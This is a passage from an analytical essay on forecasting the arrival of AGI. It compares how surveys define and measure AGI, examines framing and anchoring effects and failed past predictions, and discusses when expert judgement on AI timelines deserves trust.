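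The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by desk work alone and allows AI to fail at one in ten useful tasks in each occupation. It also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. Otherwise, professionals who got better at their jobs by using AI would keep raising the standard. The main text of the institute's results defines AGI against a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote defines it against "the top human performance", which is harder to beat.

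| Event | How much work | Human standard | Physical work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | Not stated | Nobody named |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Included | Nobody named |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Every occupation | Human workers, on quality and cost | Included | Nobody named |
| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | Four tests | Set test by test | Left out | Metaculus |
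| "General" AI, Metaculus | Four tests | Set test by test | One assembly job | Metaculus |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025, at up to five times the cost | Left out | A majority of its panel |

Nobody could directly observe the arrival of HLMI or FAOL, because both are defined by what machines *could* do. For the narrower tasks in its survey, AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could have a machine doing it within a year if it chose to. To apply that test to every task, somebody would have to judge what laboratories could build but haven't.

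Metaculus's tests are much easier to check, but they may not measure what people care about. A program could pass all four tests and still be a poor accountant. The tests could also exclude a program that does most of the world's accounting, because no one had trained it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Forecasting what a panel will decide

The Forecasting Research Institute settles its question by asking its own panel, which gives a clear procedure for an event that no single test can detect. But panelists then have to forecast each other's opinions, and this has already caused one serious mistake.

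In an early round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But two panelists could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, and so give no chance to a clear case of the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and expect that otherwise nobody will.

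In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report. The institute's later question about AGI asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. This wording is safer because the event either happens or doesn't.

### The early polls

Experts have been estimating when human-level AI will arrive since at least 1972, and the event they are asked about has changed from poll to poll. Müller and Bostrom collected the earlier polls. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". Of the answers he plotted, 1% were for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty.

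At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose more than fifty years, and another 41% chose never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040, and a school exam taken by nine-year-olds by 2030. The two polls can't show whether anyone had become more optimistic, because the second asked different people about easier events.

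Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample and a question that others could repeat. They wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. Before asking for dates, they had respondents tick research approaches that might lead to HLMI, hoping this would make them think about what HLMI would require. Respondents then gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

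The 2040 depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

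People who attended conferences on AGI supplied 42% of the replies, and the overall median was the same as theirs. The medians for the other three groups were eight to ten years later.

The way Müller and Bostrom counted the answers also affected the results. The average year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise an average. Müller and Bostrom also left out "never" answers, which 28 people gave for the 90% level. If all 170 people answered and "never" counts as later than any year, the median for 90% moves from about the 71st earliest answer to about the 85th, so the reported median of 2075 is probably too early.

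Müller and Bostrom's survey and AI Impacts' 2016 survey both asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, but they defined it differently. Müller and Bostrom meant machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts meant machines that could outperform human workers at every task. A reader who compared the resulting estimates, 2040 and 2061, without knowing this could easily conclude that experts had become more pessimistic.

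### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times with almost the same questions, which makes it the best record of how researchers' answers have changed. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, covers the 2016 round and is the source for its number of replies.

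| Collected | Invited | Replies | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors at two venues | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | Portfolio |

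Portfolio gives the HLMI date in the 2022 round as 2059 instead of 2060. The table leaves out a 2019 follow-up by other researchers because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

The response rate has halved since 2016, which could bias the results if people who expect early dates are more likely to reply. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the subject only vaguely in its invitations and offering everyone $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. It also checked whether people with particular views were more likely to take part, and found no signs of a difference that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. This eases the concern about bias, but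 it also means that most of the dates come from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

The larger set of venues doesn't explain the drop from 2060 to 2047 either, because the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the rest. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys and gave researchers new evidence, but their forecasts shifted by oddly uneven amounts. AI Impacts also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of just one year, while the date for HLMI moved by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48.

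Part of the reason may be that a median moves easily when a forecast is spread over many years. Suppose a researcher's cumulative probability of HLMI rises by one percentage point a year around her median. If she becomes ten points more confident that HLMI will have arrived by any given date, her median moves ten years earlier. If her probability rose by ten points a year instead, the same change would move her median by only one year. The HLMI and FAOL dates can therefore shift a lot without a large change of opinion.

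AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and averages the curves. The single year it publishes, 2047, is when the average curve reaches 50%. That year also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed, and their individual curves varied widely on either side of the average.

### Tasks and occupations

Anyone who accepts both definitions should expect FAOL no later than HLMI and give it at least as high a probability in every year. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. But the survey forecasts put FAOL later each time, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

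In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a different 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL), so the gap between the two sets of answers doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues point to two differences in the questionnaire that may have contributed to the gap.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Such a condition makes a median earlier, as it does for the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the 69-year gap.

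Before asking the FAOL question, AI Impacts also asked respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for "all occupations". The HLMI group had no such prompt and may have pictured more ordinary tasks. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group the same questions first.

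Readers of the results also disagree about what full automation of labor (FAOL) means. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although AI Impacts told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". If policy analysts can read the question that way, some respondents may have too, and the 2116 estimate would then include the years employers take to buy the machines.

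AI Impacts got a third date indirectly. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way in that time, the rest would take another twenty years at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. But each projection concerns a single area of AI, and some areas will take longer than others. The projections don't show whether 2047 or 2116 is nearer to what researchers believe, so anyone who cites one of those dates should cite both.

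### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Both forms of the question measure points on the same curve, so they should give the same result. In 2023, however, answers from respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, or about 2040, while answers from those given fixed years reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not limited to one sample.

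Nobody has established which form comes closer to what people believe. But the effect matters for other surveys, because many use only one form. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's dates as the years for 25%, 50% and 75% probabilities. If their respondents react as the AI Impacts respondents did, both surveys would have got later dates by giving fixed years and asking for probabilities.

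In 2023 AI Impacts threw out 555 answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates. They may have been giving the chance of arrival within each separate period, rather than by each date as the question asked. AI Impacts kept answers of "never" but had to turn them into numbers. In 2022 it used the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years.

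### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. A striking example in this field comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a forecasting tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), and Grace and colleagues cite it as a warning about their own results.

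The institute asked college graduates how likely AI is to cause human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they saw the odds of some very unlikely events and answered in odds themselves, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

The question that gave examples also asked for odds instead of percentages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to anchoring. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can hardly express a risk of one in a million, and "1%" may have been the smallest answer that came to mind. The survey also asked about extinction rather than dates, and its respondents were not experts. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training may partly protect them from such effects. They add that those of their respondents who had thought most about AI risk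 gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, although one might expect practice in thinking about rare events to lower such estimates.

Questions about dates also contain possible anchors. A respondent who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" learns what range the survey's designers consider reasonable, and might answer differently after reading "2, 5 and 10". Answers to AI Impacts' two forms of question differ by a factor of two for HLMI, which is far smaller than the factor of 750,000 but still enough to move a date by 17 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

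### Whether AGI is a threshold at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI will not cross any line after which the world is suddenly different. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked at its first test and had obvious military importance. A company that announced AGI would have a system somewhat better than its previous one, and businesses would need years or decades to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such an announcement would give governments and firms little reason to act, whatever definition of AGI the company used.

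AI's abilities have developed unevenly. Grace and colleagues mention a review published in April 2024, which found that AI had overtaken people on some tests of image classification and English comprehension but still trailed them in planning and competition mathematics. Three months later, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If abilities keep arriving one at a time, in an order few people expect, there may be no single day on which AI becomes general.

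One can reply that "every task" is still a definite target. In an economy with only ten tasks, machines might become able to do one in each of these years: 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2050 and 2075. Progress would be gradual and very uneven, yet machines would first be able to do most of the tasks in 2033, 90% in 2050 and all of them in 2075. These are exact dates that a forecaster could get right or wrong.

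The example also shows a weakness in the reply, because the people in this economy would have felt most of the effects of AI long before 2075, and the last task might not matter to anyone. "Every task" is definite only because it includes the last exception, so Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that a government would learn little from its date. A real economy also has no agreed list of tasks, and people keep inventing new ones.

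I think the objection works against treating AGI as one event, but it doesn't work against dates.

A government can ask experts when machines will reach the threshold that matters for its own decision, without mentioning "AGI". One planning a retraining scheme needs to know when machines will be able to do most desk jobs, while one worried about factory work needs to know when robots will be able to do it.

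### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In September 2026, people argued about whether AGI had arrived without sharing a definition of it. OpenAI began rolling out its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Four days later, the newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined *AGI has arrived*, which reported that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, denied that Astra was AGI.

Much of the discussion concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

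Even an undisputed score of 100% would not have settled whether AGI had arrived, because none of the definitions in use includes this benchmark. To meet AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, somebody would have to show that machines can also wire houses and do all other physical work. To meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, somebody would have to compare Astra with very good professionals in every desk occupation and convince most of the panel.

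According to Playtech, the Cybernews poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This looser definition is easier to meet, which may be why more than a fifth of respondents said, about a month after Astra's release, that AGI already existed. Those respondents may agree with Marcus about what Astra can do and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

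Around this time, Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Someone who counts Astra as AGI could say the prediction was wrong from the start, because AGI had arrived before he made it. Someone who insists on HLMI could mark it wrong at the end of 2027, even if AI had taken over most office work by then. Unless a definition is fixed in advance, people can choose whichever one suits them after seeing the result.

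### What a usable question must state

A question that avoids these problems might read as follows:

> By 31 December 2036, will an AI system that the public can buy do at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in each of 50 mainly non-physical occupations? It must do them as well as a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025, for no more than five times the human cost. A named panel will draw the occupations at random, compare the work without knowing who or what produced it, and decide by majority vote. Forecasts should allow for the possibility that science or the economy is disrupted.

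The question specifies how much work the system has to do, which people it has to match, how much it may cost and whether it has to be on sale. It also specifies who will judge the outcome, what evidence they will use, and whether forecasters should allow for wars, disasters and new laws. It uses 50 occupations drawn at random, which a panel could test in practice, instead of "every occupation", which nobody could check.

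Researchers should ask the same question about several other years and let respondents give a probability that AGI never arrives. A random half of the respondents should instead get fixed probabilities and supply the matching years. If the two halves' answers differ by 17 years, readers need to see both results, because a combined date would hide how much the wording affected the answers.

Because the question counts only systems "on public sale", a system that a company keeps for its own use can't change the answer to "yes", however capable it is. Estimating when AI could take over research inside an AI company requires a separate question, with judges who have access to the company.

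## When expert judgement deserves trust

A carefully worded question helps only if respondents know something about the answer. AI researchers know a lot about AI, but that doesn't by itself make them good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Psychologists have compared professions where experienced people judge well with professions where they don't. Their findings suggest that an AI researcher can be skilled at one kind of forecast but no better than anyone else at another.

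### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expected to disagree about when to trust experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong. Klein had studied people whose intuitions go right, such as fire commanders who can tell that a building is about to collapse. They ended up agreeing that an intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

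1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen.
2. The person has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. In one study, some could detect a life-threatening infection before the baby's blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Infections have early signs, and the nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Share traders also get plenty of practice and feedback, but they don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

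People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

An expert's confidence is weak evidence that she has met the two conditions. When Kahneman served in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

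Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained that researchers had come to different views of experts because they studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields like physics. He found skilled judgement among astronomers, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges, and poor judgement among stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think that most professions have it.

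### Next year's capabilities and the date of AGI

Shanteau also listed the task features that go with good and poor expert performance. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises them in ten pairs. The first column below gives the favourable feature from each pair. The other two columns apply it to predicting what AI systems will do next year and to predicting when AGI will arrive. Some of the entries in those two columns are debatable.

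| Experts do better when | Next year's capabilities | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays still | Partly: a year limits how much can change | No: methods, budgets and laws can all change |
| They judge things, not behaviour | Partly: companies decide what to build and release | Partly: investors and governments matter as well |
| They agree on what they are looking at | Mostly: they can name the same test | No: their definitions differ |
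| The problem is fairly predictable | Partly: some measured trends have lasted for years | Unknown: nobody knows where the trends lead |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes, every year | No |
| Feedback is available | Yes, within a year | Only when a date passes or AGI arrives |
| Objective analysis is possible | Mostly: test scores | Partly: getting from test scores to AGI takes judgement |
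| The problem splits into parts | Yes, task by task | Partly: nobody can check that the list of parts is complete |
| Decision aids are common | Partly: records of past scores | Partly: models exist, but no past arrival to test them on |

Armstrong and Sotala thought the tolerance for errors was the only feature that clearly favoured people who predict AI. They were most worried about the lack of feedback. A researcher who predicts twenty capabilities every January will have 200 results after ten years, and can see which kinds of progress she tends to overrate. If she also predicts every January that AGI is twenty years away, she will still have no results for those ten predictions.

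Whether dating AGI meets the condition of regularity depends on what AGI still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video games usually come out late, but the announced dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes creative work. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they at least know exactly what the proof has to show. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power to AGI treats the problem as grind, so she should give readers a reason to think that no new insight is needed. Experts disagree about that, and about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI needs a breakthrough.

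Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also reason. An astronomer can date an eclipse two centuries ahead without ever getting feedback on that forecast, because she calculates it from a theory that has passed many other tests. So the two conditions don't rule out a good argument for a date. They do imply that an AI researcher's *feeling* about the date deserves no extra weight, so a listener has to judge her argument as if a stranger had made it. To do this, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the prediction would be just as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett.

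Replacing the expert with a formula often helps where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in 65. But building such a rule requires a set of similar cases with known outcomes, and there are none for AGI.

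### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether experts' dates for AGI had been as poor as the theory implied. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature on their behalf, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the source was a survey. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or a much stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. These choices matter because someone who wrote "within a hundred years" could end up with a date fifty years earlier than someone who wrote "in about a hundred years", although they probably meant much the same.

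The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular suspicions about forecasters. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always expect AI in about twenty years. They found some support for this, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead.

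Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell in the same range, and that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical overall. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed looked almost identical too. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that being an AI expert did not help people predict dates.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion. This entry appeared 62 times, the same as the number of "experts" in the study. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert.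 Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and at least three others appeared in both groups because they had explained some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields. AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. The last column below covers only predictions made since 2000.

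| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, so the data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates. The wide disagreement remains, and so does the clustering, though mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. These findings come from very few people, as the data since 2000 include only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others.

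These figures don't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusual. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, and in about half of the comparisons the survey's median date was clearly later. It put the typical difference at roughly a decade.

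One unflattering explanation for why forecasts cluster around twenty years away is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound important and can't be proved wrong before she retires. But a reasonable forecaster could produce the same pattern. Suppose he thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. His median is then twenty years away in 1970, in 1990 and in 2010. He may be wrong to keep the 3.4% unchanged, though. By 2010 he has seen forty years without AGI, which he would have thought only 25% likely in 1970, and he should start to wonder whether the yearly chance is lower.

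### Three predictions that failed

Six of the predictions in AI Impacts' version of the data date from before 1980. All six put AI less than thirty years away, and thirty years is the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of this would be only 1 in 64. The best-known failed predictions come from the same period.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Simon had helped write some of the first AI programs. He was also a pioneer in the study of expertise, and Kahneman and Klein take their definition of intuition from him. His prediction had a clear date and a demanding standard, so anyone could see in 1985 that it had failed. He lacked evidence about most of the work in question. His programs could prove theorems and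 solve puzzles, but that was little evidence of whether a machine could cook a meal or calm a frightened patient. He also had a warning from an earlier prediction. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and by 1965 chess programs still played badly. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". A generation has no fixed length and "substantially" is open to interpretation, so it would be hard to say on any particular day that the prediction had failed. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine making a much more specific prediction, that a machine with "the general intelligence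 of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The quoted prediction had a deadline, but no test for average intelligence and no argument for why eight years would be enough. Armstrong and Sotala's data include Darrach's article under "expert authority", and Grace lists Darrach among the people who look misplaced there if "expert" means someone who works in AI.

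Geoffrey Hinton made a different kind of mistake when he used his expertise in one of a radiologist's tasks to make a forecast about the whole job. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hinton had done as much as anyone to make neural networks good at recognising images, and he was forecasting only a few years ahead in that field. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals have to consider who is liable for a missed tumour. The ten years end in 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

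These cases are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often experts fail. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, only 1% of the plotted answers were for ten years, so Minsky's reported optimism was far from typical. In *AI Timelines*, a summary of research by the funder Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky accepts that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 but adds that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. Experts have also expected progress to be slower than it was. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

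### How far ahead experts can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts. Over about fifteen years he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On long-term questions, the experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and the experts journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate.

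Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure of long-term political forecasts to the environment rather than the experts, and call such forecasting "simply impossible". They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. A forecaster in 1870 could not have predicted the sex of those eggs, however much they studied.

This is too pessimistic for some subjects. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, one of the few studies to score experts' probabilities over as long as 25 years. The forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where specialists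 had no advantage in the short run, as the forecasts looked further ahead.

Like nuclear weapons, AGI takes years of visible investment by a small number of organisations. But a specialist in 1988 could learn from several countries that had already built a bomb and others that had tried and stopped, while an AI forecaster has no such cases. The result still suggests testing AI experts on short-range forecasts. If they can't beat well-informed outsiders at predicting the next year or two, there is little reason to think they will do so over twenty years.

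### What each group knows

Karnofsky argues that no job or qualification makes someone an expert on when advanced AI will arrive. The question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory, and each group that offers dates knows part of what is needed. He thinks answering it is more like building an election model than doing academic political science.

| Group | What its members know | What may bias them |
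|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Unreleased systems and how much those systems speed up their own work | They may have joined because they expected AGI soon, and their employer can profit from an early date |
| Academic researchers | How methods work and where they fail, especially in their own area | They see the newest systems later, and most have not thought about the date for long |
| Superforecasters | How to weigh evidence and put a number on events a year or so away | They often know little about AI, and the habits that win short-range contests may not suit unprecedented change |
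| Forecasting specialists | The trends, models and arguments about AGI | People who think AGI is near are more likely to enter the field, and they read each other's work |

Karnofsky compares relying on AI researchers alone to asking oil or solar companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the answer, but forecasting AI is a different activity from building it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence protects against bias but gives forecasters less information. 80,000 Hours points out that laboratory leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, partly because they see the next systems before anyone else. METR's stay inside Anthropic was one attempt to get inside information free of the company's interests, although Anthropic still decided what METR could publish.

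Even among skilled forecasters, the results depend on who chooses to take part. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 33 superforecasters about AGI as Metaculus defines it, and their median estimate was a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, gave about 28% by 2030 for the same definition. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and explains some of the difference. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters, and were more interested in it to begin with. Readers can't tell from the forecasts alone whether this made Samotsvety better informed or more biased.

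The superforecasters' answers were also unstable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a follow-up survey they gave a 13% chance that AI would fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, by 2070. The answers from the institute's superforecasters this spring imply a chance of roughly 40% for AGI by 2047. The newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, and some of the forecasters may be different. But the estimate roughly tripled in under four years, for a date 23 years earlier, so the group did not have firm knowledge in 2022. The analysis of the 2022 answers acknowledges that nobody has tested superforecasters over so long a period.

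### When to defer

Most people who need a date for AGI can't spend years studying the question, so they have to decide whose judgement to adopt. The March 2026 post *why should i have opinions about ai timelines*, on the forum LessWrong, begins with this problem. Its author had reasoned that people like Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra had better information and had spent thousands more hours on the subject than the author had, so trying to improve on their dates would probably fail. Because the forecasters disagreed with each other, the author half-seriously considered assigning one to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

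The author came to reject this, partly because any choice of expert already involves a judgement about AGI. Someone choosing between superforecasters and laboratory heads, for example, has to decide whether a record of accuracy matters more than inside information. The post recommends "mindful" deference, where a person relies on experts but learns enough to understand why they believe what they do. It doesn't recommend working everything out alone, because people who reason from first principles about a complicated subject often reach conclusions that are consistent but absurd.

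Understanding the reasons behind a forecast helps people update it when news arrives. Suppose an official copies "50% by 2033" from a forecaster, and then a company announces a system that completes month-long software projects. If the forecaster already expected such a system by now, the date should stay the same. If she didn't expect one until 2030, the date should move much earlier. The official can't tell which applies without knowing the reasoning behind the forecast.

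Kahneman and Klein's two conditions suggest trusting experts on some questions but not others. The official can reasonably take a laboratory engineer's word on whether next year's model will handle a certain kind of programming task, if the engineer has made such predictions before and seen how they turned out. She can also take an economist's word on how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies. But nobody has had feedback on whether current methods will lead to AGI. On that question, she should ask for the expert's argument, find out which step critics reject, and, if she can't settle the disagreement, keep a range of estimates wide enough to include both sides.

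80,000 Hours argues that even a divided group of experts should be taken seriously. If 30% of experts say that an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, a passenger shouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. The comparison overstates how much AI forecasters know, because aircraft engineers have inspected thousands of planes and learned from past crashes, while experts on AGI's date have had no similar chance to learn. Even so, disagreement among experts doesn't justify ignoring an early date, since confidence that AGI is far off would require better experts than the ones available.

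Karnofsky likewise thinks that governments can't wait for a mature field of experts to agree, because preparation takes time and every idea starts without a consensus behind it. An official can accept this and fund some preparation without adopting Karnofsky's estimate of about 50% by 2060.

Deference can also mislead other people when it is not disclosed. Suppose ten people answer a survey, and seven of them have copied one well-known forecaster who says 2030. The other three have thought about it and say 2040, 2050 and 2070. The median is 2030, and the survey appears to show strong agreement. If the seven had said they were repeating somebody else's view, a careful reader would count them as one opinion, and the median of the four remaining dates would be 2045.

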